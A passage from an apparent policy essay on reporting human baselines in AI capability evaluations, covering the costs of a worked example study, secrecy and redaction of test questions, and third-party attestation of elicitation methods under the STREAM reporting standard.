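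This reply is convincing for disclosure but not for running a good human baseline, which can be expensive. STREAM's invented example of good reporting has 15 experts working for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, or up to $24,000 before bonuses. The example describes their recruitment, tools, hours and pay in two paragraphs. STREAM also lets a developer cite cost as a reason for having no human baseline, though full credit requires a rough estimate of that cost.

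In the energy study, the human sessions would account for most of the budget, with £7,920 for the 396 members and £1,920 for the 32 advisers. If two graders each spend six minutes on every answer at £25 an hour, grading adds £2,240. The 80 model runs, at £1 each, bring the total to £12,160, excluding bonuses and the researcher's time. The matched run accounts for only £240 of this, about 2%, and most of that is for grading. Cost is therefore seldom a good reason for a developer that has already paid for a human baseline not to rerun the model.

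The other objection is the need for secrecy. Publishing test questions could spread dangerous information or let later models train on the answers, and publishing elicitation methods could help attackers or competitors. Much of this concern doesn't apply to the human condition. The fact that 15 biologists had eight hours and ordinary internet access would be hard to misuse. Developers can also redact sensitive details from an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, and one question reveals far less than the whole test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among recent changes to the company's safety policy. Readers who know what kind of information is missing can at least judge whether the omission affects the comparison.

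STREAM allows third-party attestation for details that have to stay private. The developer shows these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which states publicly what it has checked. Reed and colleagues recommend this for elicitation in particular. A suitable outside body could also run the energy supplier's private prompt in both conditions and publish only the scores, so readers would learn how much the set-up added without seeing the prompt.

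When an outside body attests that elicitation "followed best practices", it should also say whether people and the model received the same instructions apart from a published list of differences, which side had more tools or attempts, and whether anyone had refined the prompt on the test questions. Without these details, the attestation shows only that the evaluators tested the model well, which isn't enough for a comparison with people.

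Attestation also requires trust in whoever provides it. Under the guidelines for randomised trials, researchers should disclose any support from a company whose product they are evaluating, including free access to its models. An attesting body should do the same, and should keep the private files so that another examiner can check them if someone disputes the result.
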